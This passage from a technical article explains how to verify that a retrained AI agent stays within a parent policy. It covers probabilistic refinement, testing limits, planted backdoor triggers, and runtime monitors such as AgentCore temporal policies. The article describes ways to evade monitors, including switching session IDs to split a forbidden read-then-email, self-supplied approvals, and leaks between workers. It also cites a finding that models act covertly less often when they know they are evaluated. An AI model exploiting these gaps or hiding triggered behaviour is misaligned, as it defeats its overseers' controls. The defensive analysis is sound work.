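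A threshold alone can also miss a large increase in a behaviour's probability. With a threshold of one in a million, a behaviour that rises from two in a million to 50 per cent passes the check, because its probability is above the threshold in both models. The comparison therefore needs to include how likely the behaviour is in each model.

### Matching probabilities exactly

Markov processes offer a precise comparison. In a Markov chain, the next event and state are random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. In a Markov decision process (MDP), a controller picks one of several such sets of probabilities before each step. The controller's rule for picking is called its strategy, and it may be random and may depend on the history.

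*Trace Refinement in Labelled Markov Decision Processes* (Fijalkow, Kiefer and Shirmohammadi, 2015) studies when one MDP can reproduce the behaviour of another. If the child and parent are both modelled as MDPs, the child refines the parent when, for every strategy of the child, the parent has a strategy that gives every trace exactly the same probability.

Suppose the child issues a refund for 70 per cent of requests and sends the rest to a manager. If the parent's controller may choose either action each time, it can choose refunds with a probability of 70 per cent, so the child passes the check. If the parent is a Markov chain that chooses each action with a probability of 50 per cent, the child fails, even though the child and parent allow the same traces.

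Whether an algorithm can decide the question depends mainly on the parent:

| Child | Parent | Can an algorithm decide refinement? |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain or MDP | Markov chain | Yes, in polynomial time |
| Markov chain or MDP | MDP | No, not in every case |

No algorithm can decide whether a given probabilistic machine accepts every word with a probability of at least one half. Fijalkow and colleagues use this to prove the negative result. From any such machine, they build a parent that can match one simple Markov chain if and only if the machine meets this condition. Checking for a match is difficult partly because the parent's strategy may need unlimited memory, even when the child is a Markov chain.

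The question becomes decidable under some restrictions on strategies. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state, and a pure one doesn't choose at random. For the restricted versions that Fijalkow and colleagues study, the complexity lies between NP and PSPACE, so large cases may still take too long. If the child is a Markov chain and the parent has a matching memoryless strategy, refinement also holds without the restriction. If the parent has none, a strategy that uses memory might still match the child.

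The polynomial result is of limited help for restricted models, because a parent that is a Markov chain has no choices and the child must copy its probabilities exactly. If the parent deletes records in 5 per cent of cases and the child never does, the child fails the test, because some other action must have become more likely. The test is better suited to checking that a new version of a model behaves exactly like the old one.

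Even that use is impractical for a language model itself. A model that reads at most 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can be described as a Markov chain with a state for each possible text, but the chain has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ states, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states won't finish. The method is realistic only for small models of an agent's behaviour, and the result then depends on how accurate those models are.

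### How a filter can make rare behaviour common

Requiring the child to be no more likely than the parent to produce each output doesn't work either. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so if none of them rises, none can fall. A workable requirement allows an increase of up to some factor k:

πC(w) ≤ k · πP(w) for every output w,

where πC and πP are the probabilities under the child and the parent. Any behaviour with probability p in the parent then has a probability of at most kp in the child.

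A filter shows how large this factor can be. Suppose the child is the parent model with software that keeps sampling until an output passes a filter, and that 1 per cent of the parent's outputs pass. The filter accepts only replies that close the ticket in one step. One in a million of the parent's outputs issues a refund without checking the customer's identity, and all these outputs close the ticket in one step. In 100 million outputs from the parent, the numbers would on average be:

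| | All outputs | Refunds without an identity check | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the filter | 100,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the filter | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

The parent can produce every one of the child's outputs, so containment holds. But the unsafe refund is now 100 times as common. If q is the share of all outputs that pass and r is the share of unsafe outputs that pass, its new probability is

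p × r / q.

Here that is 10⁻⁶ × 1 / 0.01 = 10⁻⁴. Since r can't exceed 1, filtering can raise the probability by at most a factor of 1/q. A filter that accepts 99 per cent of outputs can therefore raise the probability of any behaviour by only about 1 per cent. A strict filter can also make the child safer. If only one in 1,000 of the unsafe outputs passed, their probability after filtering would fall to one in 10 million.

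The increase comes from sampling again. If the software instead does nothing when an output fails, the unsafe refund still occurs in at most one in a million requests. But the agent would then do nothing for 99 per cent of requests, so a developer might prefer to retry. Before choosing, the developer should measure how often ordinary and unsafe outputs pass.

Repeated filtering can compound increases in probability. If a filter accepts half of the parent's choices at each step, a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely, although a check of any single step would show at most a doubling.

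Retraining has no pass rate from which to calculate a limit. It can make a one-in-a-million behaviour the child's usual response, either in general or only after a phrase that nobody has tested.

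## Testing an agent whose internal state is hidden

After retraining, there is often no written child policy, so a company can check only claim (d), that the parent policy allows every trace the agent produces. The company can test this by sending the agent inputs and recording its actions. A single forbidden trace disproves the claim. A passed test shows only that the agent stayed within the parent policy in that run, because its behavior in other runs may depend on hidden state.

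### Where hidden state sits

A language model's weights, the numbers learned in training, normally stay fixed while the model runs, but its context changes. The context is all the text the model is working from, including instructions, messages, tool results and its own earlier output. The model uses its weights and context to compute activations, intermediate numbers that determine the probability of each next token. Anyone with the weights and the full context can recompute the activations. Customers of a hosted model usually don't have the weights, and may not have the full context either if the provider adds its own instructions or withholds the model's reasoning.

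Notes and files carry state from one session to the next. Suppose the support agent saves the note "customer 123 is already verified" on Monday, then reads it on Friday and issues a refund without an identity check. A test that starts with empty notes won't reproduce this. State can also carry over through places that nobody thinks of as the agent's memory, such as ticket comments.

Messages between agents spread the state further. If the support agent consults a billing agent, its next action depends partly on the billing agent's context. Resetting only the support agent between tests leaves that context in place, so the tester has to treat the two agents and their files as one system and reset all of it.

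Hidden state can make a test result misleading even if the tester repeats the test many times. Write m for the hidden state. A tester who sees only the history h measures an average over the hidden states that occur in the tests:

π(e | h) = Σₘ P(m | h) · π(e | h, m).

Suppose the agent never skips the identity check when its notes are empty, but skips it half the time when they contain Monday's note. If one real session in ten starts with such a note and the rest start with empty notes, the agent skips the check in 5 per cent of real sessions. Tests that all start with empty notes would show a rate of zero.

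### Why no finite set of tests is enough

In 1956, Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a machine from its inputs and outputs alone. Every finite set of such tests misses some faulty machine. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) gives a short proof. If the longest test has N inputs, a machine that behaves correctly for the first N inputs and incorrectly afterwards passes every test. Longer tests would catch that machine but miss one that fails later.

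Moore also described the combination lock, a machine that misbehaves only after one sequence of inputs. Suppose a tester can send an agent any of ten kinds of customer message at each step, and the agent has seven hidden states. In each of the first six, one kind of message moves it to the next state and the other nine send it back to the first. The agent emails a payment record to an outsider only in the seventh state. Its visible behaviour is the same in the first six, so the tester gets no hint that a sequence is partly right.

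Only one of the million possible six-message sequences opens the lock. If each attempt takes ten seconds, trying them all takes about 116 days. Each further step multiplies the time by ten, so a twelve-step lock would take about 317,000 years.

Choosing the order of tests more cleverly doesn't remove the problem, as Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis showed in *Black Box Checking* (1999). Suppose a tester sends a harmless agent fewer than a million messages and declares it safe. Each message completes at most one new sequence of six, so at least one of the million possible sequences never occurred. An agent whose lock opens on that sequence would have responded identically, and the tester would have declared it safe too. With p possible inputs and n states, the tester therefore needs at least on the order of pⁿ⁻¹ inputs in the worst case.

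By contrast, someone who already knows the sequence can confirm the fault in six steps.

Peled and colleagues describe combination locks as pathological cases. They also show that if a machine's steps are chosen at random, a tester can almost always find an existing error in polynomial time, because short sequences reach every reachable state. This is encouraging for ordinary bugs, but a language model's responses aren't chosen at random, and a planted trigger phrase is more like a combination lock. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token phrases.

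### Comparing the agent with a known model

Testing can guarantee that an agent behaves as specified if the tester knows an upper bound on how many states the agent has. Conformance testing takes this bound and a finite machine that describes how the agent should behave, and produces a list of tests. An agent within the bound can pass them all only if it is equivalent to the machine.

Vasilevskii and Chow independently developed a standard way to construct these tests, known as the W-method. Suppose the child of the support agent should carry out every request to `refund`, `read` or `email`, except that it should refuse `email` after `read`. The machine then has the two states Unread and Read. The method has four steps:

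1. Find a short sequence that reaches each state. No input is needed for Unread, and `read` is enough for Read.
2. From each state, try every sequence of up to k + 1 inputs, where k is the number of extra states that the real agent might have.
3. End each test with inputs that tell the states apart. Here a single `email` does so, because the agent should send it in Unread and refuse in Read.
4. Compare all the responses with the machine's, and reset the agent before the next test.

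Some tests are the beginnings of longer ones and can be dropped. This leaves 5 × 3ᵏ tests:

| Extra states allowed (k) | Tests needed |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 15 |
| 5 | 1,215 |
| 10 | 295,245 |
| 20 | 17,433,922,005 |

An agent with at most seven states that passes all 1,215 tests in the third row behaves exactly as the machine does. Passing them does not guarantee this for an agent with eight states.

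Small bounds are hard to justify when nobody can see inside the system. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each extra true-or-false variable can double the number of states. If the support agent remembers ten yes-or-no facts about a customer, it may have 1,024 times as many states as its designer drew.

They offer a different assumption that allows many more states for the same number of tests: the tester can reach every state by going to a known one and then sending at most k inputs. This limits how far the extra states are from the known ones, rather than how many there are. They prove that several existing methods, including the W-method, remain reliable under this assumption. The 1,215 tests above then cover agents with as many as 607 states. In their example, a model of an internet server has 55 states and 13 inputs, and with k = 2 the assumption covers machines with up to 9,309 states.

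This helps with bugs a few steps from normal behaviour, but not with a deep combination lock, because the last state of a twelve-step lock can be twelve inputs away from every state the tester knows.

Conformance testing also requires more than containment. A child fails the test if it refuses a request that it should carry out according to its model, even if the parent policy allows the refusal. And the tester needs a model of the child, which rarely exists for a retrained agent.

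### Learning a model during the tests

Peled and colleagues proposed black-box checking for systems that come without a model. The tester builds one from the agent's responses and compares it with the parent policy along the way. Their method assumes that the tester knows all the possible inputs and an upper bound n on the number of states, can always reset the agent to the same starting state, and is dealing with a deterministic agent. It works as follows:

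1. Send some inputs and build the smallest machine that fits the responses.
2. Search this machine for a trace that the parent forbids.
3. If there is one, try it on the real agent. If the agent does it, the tester has found a real violation. If it doesn't, the machine was wrong, and the response helps to correct it.
4. If there is no forbidden trace, use conformance testing to look for differences between the machine and the agent, allowing for more and more states up to n. Any difference also leads to a better machine.
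5. If the tests up to n find no difference, the agent stays within the parent policy.

Suppose the tester tries `refund`, `read` and `email` once each on the support agent's child, resetting it every time, and the child does all three. The smallest machine that fits these results has one state, which allows all three requests in any order. That machine allows ⟨read, email⟩, which the parent forbids, so the tester tries those two requests in that order. If the child sends the email, the tester has found a violation on the fourth test. If the child refuses, the tester adds a second state to the machine.

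Finding an error is often much faster than establishing that there is none. If an agent has l states, the time to find an existing error depends mainly on l. To establish that there is no error, the tester must also rule out every possible agent with up to n states, which multiplies the time by about pⁿ⁻ˡ⁺¹, where p is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, four actual states and a bound of twelve, that factor is a billion.

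Even without a bound, the tester can run the method for as long as time allows. If the tester finds no forbidden trace, either the agent is correct or both its number of states and the length of its shortest violation exceed limits that depend on how long the test ran.

In *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the method finds errors, using 77 models that other researchers had learned from real network software and embedded controllers. Where the tester could learn the full model, checking each intermediate machine found violations with 3 per cent of the queries needed to learn the full model and check only that. On a set of difficult industrial benchmarks from 2019, where learning the full model wasn't always possible, the method found 96 per cent of the violations. It was also much better than existing model-based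 testing at finding errors that take a long sequence of inputs to trigger.

These results don't carry over directly to language models. All 77 systems are deterministic and have a fixed list of inputs, whereas a model may answer the same message differently each time. The method also needs an adapter, a piece of software that turns each abstract input into a concrete one. Writing an adapter is fairly simple for a network protocol. For an agent, an input such as "the customer asks for an email" can be worded in many ways, and a test that always uses the same wording can miss a fault that only another wording triggers.

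Pellen and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most cases to assume a known bound on the number of states, and they suggest using black-box checking mainly to find bugs quickly. That is probably its best use for agents too.

### How many states a language model can have

For a language model, the bound would have to be enormous. The previous section put the number of possible texts of up to 1,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, at about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. With a context of 100,000 tokens, the number of full contexts is

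(10⁵)^100,000 = 10^500,000.

Many of these contexts lead to the same behaviour, so the smallest machine equivalent to the model could have far fewer states. But nobody knows how to calculate that smaller number, and the guarantee requires an upper bound that is known to be large enough. With a bound of 10^500,000 states and ten inputs, the number of tests has about 10^500,000 digits.

Persistent memory increases the bound further. A file that holds 1,000 yes-or-no entries multiplies the number of states by up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. If the agent can create an unlimited number of files, there may be no finite bound.

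Complete testing is still possible for simple software around the model, such as a two-state program that enforces the email rule, because a tester can count the software's states and inputs from its design.

### What 3,000 clean runs show

Statistical testing doesn't need a bound on the number of states. Suppose an agent breaks the parent policy with probability r in each run and the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no violation in N runs is

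(1 − r)ᴺ.

If N is 3,000 and r is 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing no violation is about 5 per cent. A tester who sees no violation in 3,000 runs can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 0.1 per cent, meaning that a higher rate would produce such a result at most 5 per cent of the time. The upper bound is approximately 3/N, so 300 clean runs give a bound of about 1 per cent, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs.

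A rate of 0.1 per cent may still be too high. If the company handles 100,000 requests a day, that rate allows 100 violations daily. The filtered agent in the previous section issued unsafe refunds in one case in 10,000, so it would have a 74 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without issuing one.

If the tester sees one violation, the upper bound rises only slightly, to about 0.16 per cent, but that violation disproves claim (d).

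Passing the test is weaker evidence if the company has tested one version after another until one passed. Suppose each version has a true violation rate of 0.1 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the company tests up to 20 versions and deploys the first that passes, there is a 64 per cent chance that it will deploy one of them. To avoid this, the company can run new tests on the version it has chosen and count only those results.

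**The bound applies only to the conditions in the tests.** Suppose 1 per cent of real requests are in a language that the tests left out. The agent could break the policy on every one and still pass. Even if its violation rate on the other 99 per cent is below 0.1 per cent, the overall rate could be as high as 1.1 per cent. To get a bound of 0.1 per cent for each language or type of request, the tester needs about 3,000 clean runs for each.

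The runs must also be independent. If a tester writes 100 tickets and rewords each one 30 times, the 3,000 runs may provide little more evidence than 100 would, because the agent is likely to treat the rewordings alike. Memory that carries over between runs also makes them less independent.

Random testing provides even less evidence about whether someone could cause a violation deliberately. If every run sends six random messages to the agent with the six-step lock, the chance that at least one of 3,000 runs opens the lock is about 0.3 per cent, but a person who knows the sequence can open it every time.

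Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated.

### Turning a network into a finite machine

A checker with access to the agent's internals can try to extract a finite machine from the network and compare that machine with the parent policy. Much of this work concerns recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and summarise what they have read in a list of numbers called the state vector. The state vector makes them easier to treat as finite machines than the transformers behind current language models.

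*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses the same learning algorithm as black-box checking, but also uses the network's state vectors. The program builds a second machine by grouping similar state vectors and treating each group as one state, then compares it with the machine it has learned. Whenever the two disagree about a sequence, the program runs the network on it. The result shows either that the learned machine is wrong or that a group contains state vectors that should be separated.

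They applied this to networks that had scored 100 per cent on both their training and test data. Some of the networks had still not learned the intended rule, and the program produced sequences that those networks misclassified. This is good evidence that looking at internal states can find errors that an ordinary test set misses.

The method doesn't prove that the extracted machine matches the network, even when the two machines agree. For some networks, the search took too long and produced machines with more than 30,000 states, so Weiss and colleagues limited time and size. A machine that omits some of the network's traces can pass a containment check that the network would fail, just as a written child policy that is too strict can.

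Tool calls add another difficulty because their arguments, such as refund amounts and email addresses, can take a huge number of values. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) presents an algorithm for networks with very large or infinite sets of input symbols. The algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded runs and groups values so that a group may include extra values but doesn't omit any that belong in it.

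In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) extract grammars from transformers that can describe nested structures such as matching brackets. Their method needs only yes-or-no answers from the model. It compares the grammar with the model on random samples rather than exactly, so the result is statistical. They also found that the earlier method they built on asked only about well-formed sequences, so it learned nothing about how the model handled the rest. Someone who tests an agent with only sensible requests will similarly miss how it handles other requests. Their experiments include transformers trained on artificial bracket languages, which are far simpler than an agent's conversations.

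*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) converts transformers of the type used in language models into weighted automata, machines whose steps carry numbers such as probabilities. The paper presents this as the first formal reduction of its kind. It also explains that verification by this route has not been practical because any method that tries to capture a transformer's probabilities over a realistic vocabulary faces a basic trade-off in how much computation it needs.

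### Proving properties of small networks

Verification can also work on the network's arithmetic directly. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose a tiny network receives a customer's claim of x dollars and proposes a refund of

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 100).

To prove that it never proposes more than $100, a solver considers the possible cases:

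- If x is at most 0, both terms are zero, so y = 0.
- If x is between 0 and 100, only the first term is positive, so y = x.
- If x is above 100, y = x − (x − 100) = 100.

In every case y is at most 100, and unlike a test, the proof covers all possible claims. The difficulty is the number of cases. Each ReLU outputs either zero or a positive number, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, although a good solver can rule out most of these without checking each one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used an SMT solver of this kind to prove properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for drones, each with 300 ReLUs.

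A language model is many orders of magnitude larger than the drone networks and uses more complicated functions. The property to prove is also harder to specify. The drone networks have five numerical inputs, such as the distance to another aircraft, so a rule about them is easy to write as a formula. Nobody has a formula for all the texts that amount to a request to send a payment record to an outsider. A proof would also have to cover a whole run, not just one output, because each action changes what the model reads next.

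### Backdoors that no efficient check can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even better tools will not be able to detect hidden behaviour in every model. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's output when the input contains a secret trigger.

One example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on a sample of applications. But the company could have built in a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change an application slightly and get it approved. Spot-checks won't reveal the backdoor, because applications changed in this way almost never occur by chance.

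The proof covers two levels of access:

| What the checker has | What the checker can't do efficiently | Which models the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from both the original and the altered model | Find a single input on which they differ | Any classifier |
| The full altered model and its training data | Tell it apart from a clean model | Two specific kinds of simple network |

"Efficiently" means in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size. The first row matters for retrained agents. A company that sends its parent model to an outside firm for retraining might compare the two models' answers on many inputs. By the theorem, classifiers can be altered in ways that such a comparison will practically never detect.

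Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues don't show that any deployed model contains such a backdoor. Their models are classifiers, which give one answer to each input, so the theorem isn't directly about agents. The stronger result in the second row has been proved only for networks much simpler than a language model, but it still rules out a general and efficient inspection that would find every backdoor in every model.

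Several defences against backdoors don't rely on detecting them. If the training procedure is standard, the customer can ask for proof that the provider followed it, including proof that its random numbers were random. Another defence adds random noise to each input before the model processes it, but this works only if the defender knows roughly how much a backdoor's trigger can change the input. Further training of the finished model doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor.

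**Judging one input at a time.** In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask the defender only to decide whether the input that has just arrived is a trigger, which is easier than inspecting the whole model in advance. They also assume that the trigger is chosen at random and that the altered model differs from the original on at most a small share ε of inputs.

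A defender with unlimited computing time can collect the model's answers to a few random inputs, use them to predict its answer to the new input, and repeat this several times. If most of the predictions differ from the model's actual answer, the new input is probably a trigger. This works well when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of answers the type of model can produce.

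When computing time is limited, the defence works for any type of model that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. For some types, such as small decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, defending is easier than learning. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all programs of reasonable size. Language models are closer to that class than to small decision trees, so Christiano and colleagues' positive results do not guarantee a defence for them.

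*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how to remove a backdoor without finding it, and compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody has seen. Its example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs. Instead of asking for 7 + 5, the user picks a random number such as 20, asks for 7 + 20 and 5 − 20, then asks for the sum of the two answers. The result should still be 12, but the program is never asked for 7 + 5. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

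The same idea provably neutralises backdoors when the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns, such as being close to a linear function of the input. It needs no access to the model's weights and no assumption about who trained the model, but it does require knowing the pattern of the correct answers. No such pattern is known for choosing a support agent's next tool call. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could help with real systems.

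Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that one common type of backdoor can't be hidden as well as the 2022 theorem might suggest. In this type, the attacker influences the model only by adding training examples whose labels show whether the input is a trigger. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender can run the same training on a similar set of labelled examples, no larger than the attacker's, and get a model that recognises them too.

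Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule for triggers was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn. No setting produced a working backdoor that the defender couldn't reconstruct.

The result doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem, because the theorem concerns attackers who control more than the training labels. The result also assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggers, which in practice come from adversarial testing or investigating an incident. Kaneko treats reconstructing a known backdoor as a separate problem from discovering that a model has one, so the result doesn't help a company that has never seen its agent misbehave.

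## Enforcing the limits while the agent runs

A company that can't rule out a backdoor can still stop the agent from using one to break the parent policy. It can place an enforcement point, or monitor, between the agent and its tools, and verify the monitor instead of the agent.

### Why the agent's hidden state stops mattering

Suppose a monitor with two states, Unread and Read, checks each tool call made by the agent with the six-step lock, which emails a payment record to an outsider after one secret sequence of messages. The agent has to read the record before it can send it, and reading it moves the monitor to Read. When someone sends the secret sequence, the agent requests the email, and the monitor refuses because it is in Read. The company doesn't need to know the sequence, or even that the agent has a lock.

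Write A for the agent, M for the monitor, and A ∥ M for the two running together. An event takes effect only if the agent requests it and the monitor allows it, so

traces(A ∥ M) ⊆ traces(M).

If the company has also shown that traces(M) ⊆ traces(P), the combined system stays within the parent. This establishes claim (d), which testing could not. The argument doesn't depend on any property of A, so it still holds if somebody retrains the model, replaces it or takes control of it with a hidden instruction. The company has to search a monitor with perhaps 22 states instead of a model with 10^500,000 possible contexts.

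The argument depends on four conditions:

- Every channel through which the agent can affect the outside world passes through the monitor.
- The events that the monitor records are what really happened.
- If a rule covers several agents, the monitor keeps one history for all of them.
- The check and the action form a single step, so that nothing relevant changes between them.

Coverage is the easiest condition to break by accident. AgentCore's gateway checks only the calls that a company routes through it, so an agent that also holds a password for the payment service can bypass it. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a less obvious gap, which is that AgentCore's rules about earlier events don't control requests between a gateway and an agent in a different AWS account or Region. If a request passes through a component that the company runs, the company must also write code to forward the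 signed token that links the request to its history.

An agent can break the second condition if it supplies the evidence that a rule relies on. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) gives an example rule for a banking agent that allows a trade of $25,000 or more only after an `approve_trade` call whose input contains the status "approved". The caller writes that input, so an agent with permission to call `approve_trade` could approve its own trade. The approval rule in AWS's documentation is safer because it checks the tool's output for the approval.

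The fourth condition matters because agents can make several calls at once. InfoQ recounts an example from AWS in which a rule caps total transfers at $5,000 and three $2,000 transfers arrive together. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is zero at each check, so all three pass and $6,000 leaves the account. If the rule adds up requests, the third brings the total to $6,000 and the monitor blocks it.

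AgentCore handles authorisation requests one at a time within each session. This doesn't fix the first version of the rule, because one transfer can still be under way when the monitor checks the next. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), which describes a system that bans dangerous combinations of actions, also assumes that the monitor admits actions one at a time. Its main proof fails without this assumption.

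### Two workers and one leak

Suppose the company splits the support agent's work between a reader, which looks up payment records, and a writer, which sends email. It puts a correct copy of the two-state monitor in front of each. The reader then reads customer 123's payment record and passes the contents to the writer, which emails them outside the company:

| Event | Reader's monitor | Writer's monitor | One shared monitor |
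|---|---|---|---|
| The reader reads the record | Allows it and moves to Read | Stays in Unread | Allows it and moves to Read |
| The reader passes the contents to the writer | Stays in Read | Stays in Unread | Stays in Read |
| The writer emails an outsider | Stays in Read | Allows it | Blocks it |

One of the two separate monitors sees only ⟨read⟩, and the other sees only ⟨email⟩. The parent policy allows each of these traces but forbids the merged trace ⟨read, email⟩, which neither monitor sees. Both monitors are already correct, so verifying them more thoroughly wouldn't help. Separate monitors are enough for rules that don't depend on earlier actions, such as the $500 limit on a single refund, but not for a budget that several children share.

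Once the reader has read any payment record, the shared monitor stops the writer from emailing outsiders about anything, even if the reader has told the writer nothing. A less strict design moves the writer's monitor to Read only when the writer receives a message from an agent that is already in Read. This blocks fewer emails, but the monitors then have to observe every way the workers can exchange information, including shared files and ticket comments.

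AgentCore can act as one monitor or two, depending on how the workers sign in. According to AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, AgentCore keeps a separate history for each combination of session ID and caller identity. When a user's request passes through the gateway to an agent on AgentCore, a signed token carries both values to later calls, so workers in that chain share a history. If the workers sign in under their own identities, they get separate histories even if they send the same session ID, and the email would go out because the gateway would in effect be acting as two monitors.

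**A single agent can cause the same leak by changing sessions.** In AgentCore, each new session ID starts an empty history, and the caller supplies the ID. If the agent's own code chooses the ID, the agent can read a record in one session and email it in the next, while the record is still in its context. Muruaga tried 24 attack variants on his own system, and the only one that succeeded split the read and the send across two sessions.

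Software outside the agent should therefore assign the session ID. It should also clear the agent's context and notes whenever it starts a new session, because otherwise the agent keeps information from earlier sessions that the monitor no longer has on record.

### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider also works out which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is halt a run just before a violation. He shows that every such rule is a safety property. There are three steps in the argument:

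1. The monitor sees only the run in progress. It therefore can't enforce a rule about the whole set of possible runs, such as a secrecy rule that compares them.
2. The monitor can't see the future. If the events so far already break the rule, it must halt the run, because the agent might do nothing more. The rule therefore can't allow any longer trace that begins with those events.
3. The monitor has to act after finitely many events. If a violation never becomes visible at any finite point, there is no moment at which to halt.

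Halting the agent cannot enforce a rule that every refund must be logged. After a refund, the agent may still be about to log it, and halting the run then would prevent the log entry.

A monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce every safety property. If the agent must write a log entry within 60 seconds, the monitor can detect a missed deadline as soon as it happens, but it can't prevent one by stopping time from passing. Basin and colleagues therefore distinguish events that a monitor can block from events that it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

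**Monitors that edit the run.** In the early 2000s, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied edit automata, which are monitors that can also suppress an action or insert one of their own. These monitors can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. For the log duty, an edit automaton has two options:

- It can let the refund through and then write the log entry itself.
- It can hold back the refund until the agent requests the log entry, and then carry out both. If the agent never requests the entry, the refund never happens and there is nothing to log.

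Inserting the log entry fails if the log service goes down just after the refund. Holding back the refund can leave the agent stuck, because agents often wait for the result of one call before making the next. Muruaga's monitor writes its audit record before each action and refuses the action if the record store is unavailable. The duty to log becomes a rule that the record must come before the action, which a monitor can enforce by refusing calls.

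Most agent gateways today refuse a disallowed call and let the agent continue, which is a simple form of suppression. This is safe for rules about what the agent may do, because the refused call has no effect and the monitor checks whatever the agent tries next.

Insertion is less common, but *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language that supports it. Each rule names a triggering event, the conditions to test, and a response. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user, have the language model reconsider, or carry out a predefined action. For containment, the traces of M have to include every action the monitor inserts, because a badly chosen one could break the parent policy.

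Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, address the risk that an agent spends its whole budget and produces nothing. As the budget runs down, their monitor narrows the permitted actions to ones that save a draft or partial result. It doesn't insert the saving step, so an agent that does nothing still leaves no result.

A monitor can insert only actions that it can perform itself. It can write a log entry, but if the policy requires a helpful answer to each customer, the monitor would need its own language model.

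### Rules about history in AgentCore

AgentCore's gateway refuses every call that no rule permits. When an agent requests its list of tools, the gateway also leaves out any tool that the rules never permit, so the model never sees it.

At first, each decision depended on a single request. In August 2026, AWS added temporal policies, which are rules written in Dogwood about earlier events in the same session. For each call, the gateway looks up the relevant history, evaluates the rules, and records its decision. If it allows the call, it adds the result to the history when the tool finishes. The support agent's email rule fits this system well. AWS gives a similar example in which an agent that has read a patient's chart can't send external notifications for the rest of the session.

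The monitor argument still requires comparing these rules with the parent policy, as AWS's seven banking rules show. They are meant to apply together, but as printed, all seven are permit rules. In Dogwood, as in Cedar, one matching permit rule is enough to allow a call unless a forbid rule blocks it. For example, an agent might look up a share price and, four seconds later, request a $30,000 trade without approval. The approval rule doesn't permit the trade, but the fresh-price rule does, so the trade goes through.

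Another of the seven rules has its condition reversed. AWS explains that the agent should lose the ability to trade after 15 minutes without contact from a human adviser, but the printed rule permits trades *unless* the adviser has been in contact in the last 15 minutes. A company could fix both problems by writing each requirement as a forbid rule, such as one that forbids trades unless the adviser has been in contact in the last 15 minutes.

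Cedar's solver can't check these rules directly, because its analysis tools don't support conditions about the past. AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason, InfoQ reports. An engineer could replace each such condition with an unknown true-or-false value and compare the resulting Cedar policies. The solver would then find the $30,000 trade with a fresh price and no approval. This method ignores how events affect one another, so it may raise false alarms. For a small policy, the engineer could instead draw the state machine by hand and search pairs of states.

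**AgentCore keeps events for only 24 hours.** A session expires only after 24 hours without activity, so a busy session can last longer than its recorded history. If the support agent reads a payment record at 9:00 on Monday and keeps working, the gateway will no longer have a record of the read by 9:01 on Tuesday and can allow an external email. The parent policy forbids that email for the rest of the session, so containment fails. The company can avoid this by starting a new session with a cleared context at least every 24 hours.

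Agents also have to start a new session with an empty history when somebody adds or updates a temporal policy, because AgentCore ends the active sessions. AWS does this to avoid applying new rules to events recorded under old ones. But an agent that read a payment record before the change may still have it in its context, even though the new history doesn't include that read.

AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes separate usage limits that don't depend on session IDs. They cap each user's requests, tokens and connection time across everything behind the gateway, which can slow down an agent that keeps opening new sessions. The caps cover only periods of a second or a minute, so they can't enforce the support agent's $1,000 total.

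AWS gives no violation rates or typical delays for temporal policies, although customers can measure the delay themselves. According to InfoQ, evaluation time can grow with the length of the event log. The log is also a new risk because it stores the inputs and outputs of tool calls, which may include the payment records that the rules are meant to protect.

### Measured results for AgentSpec

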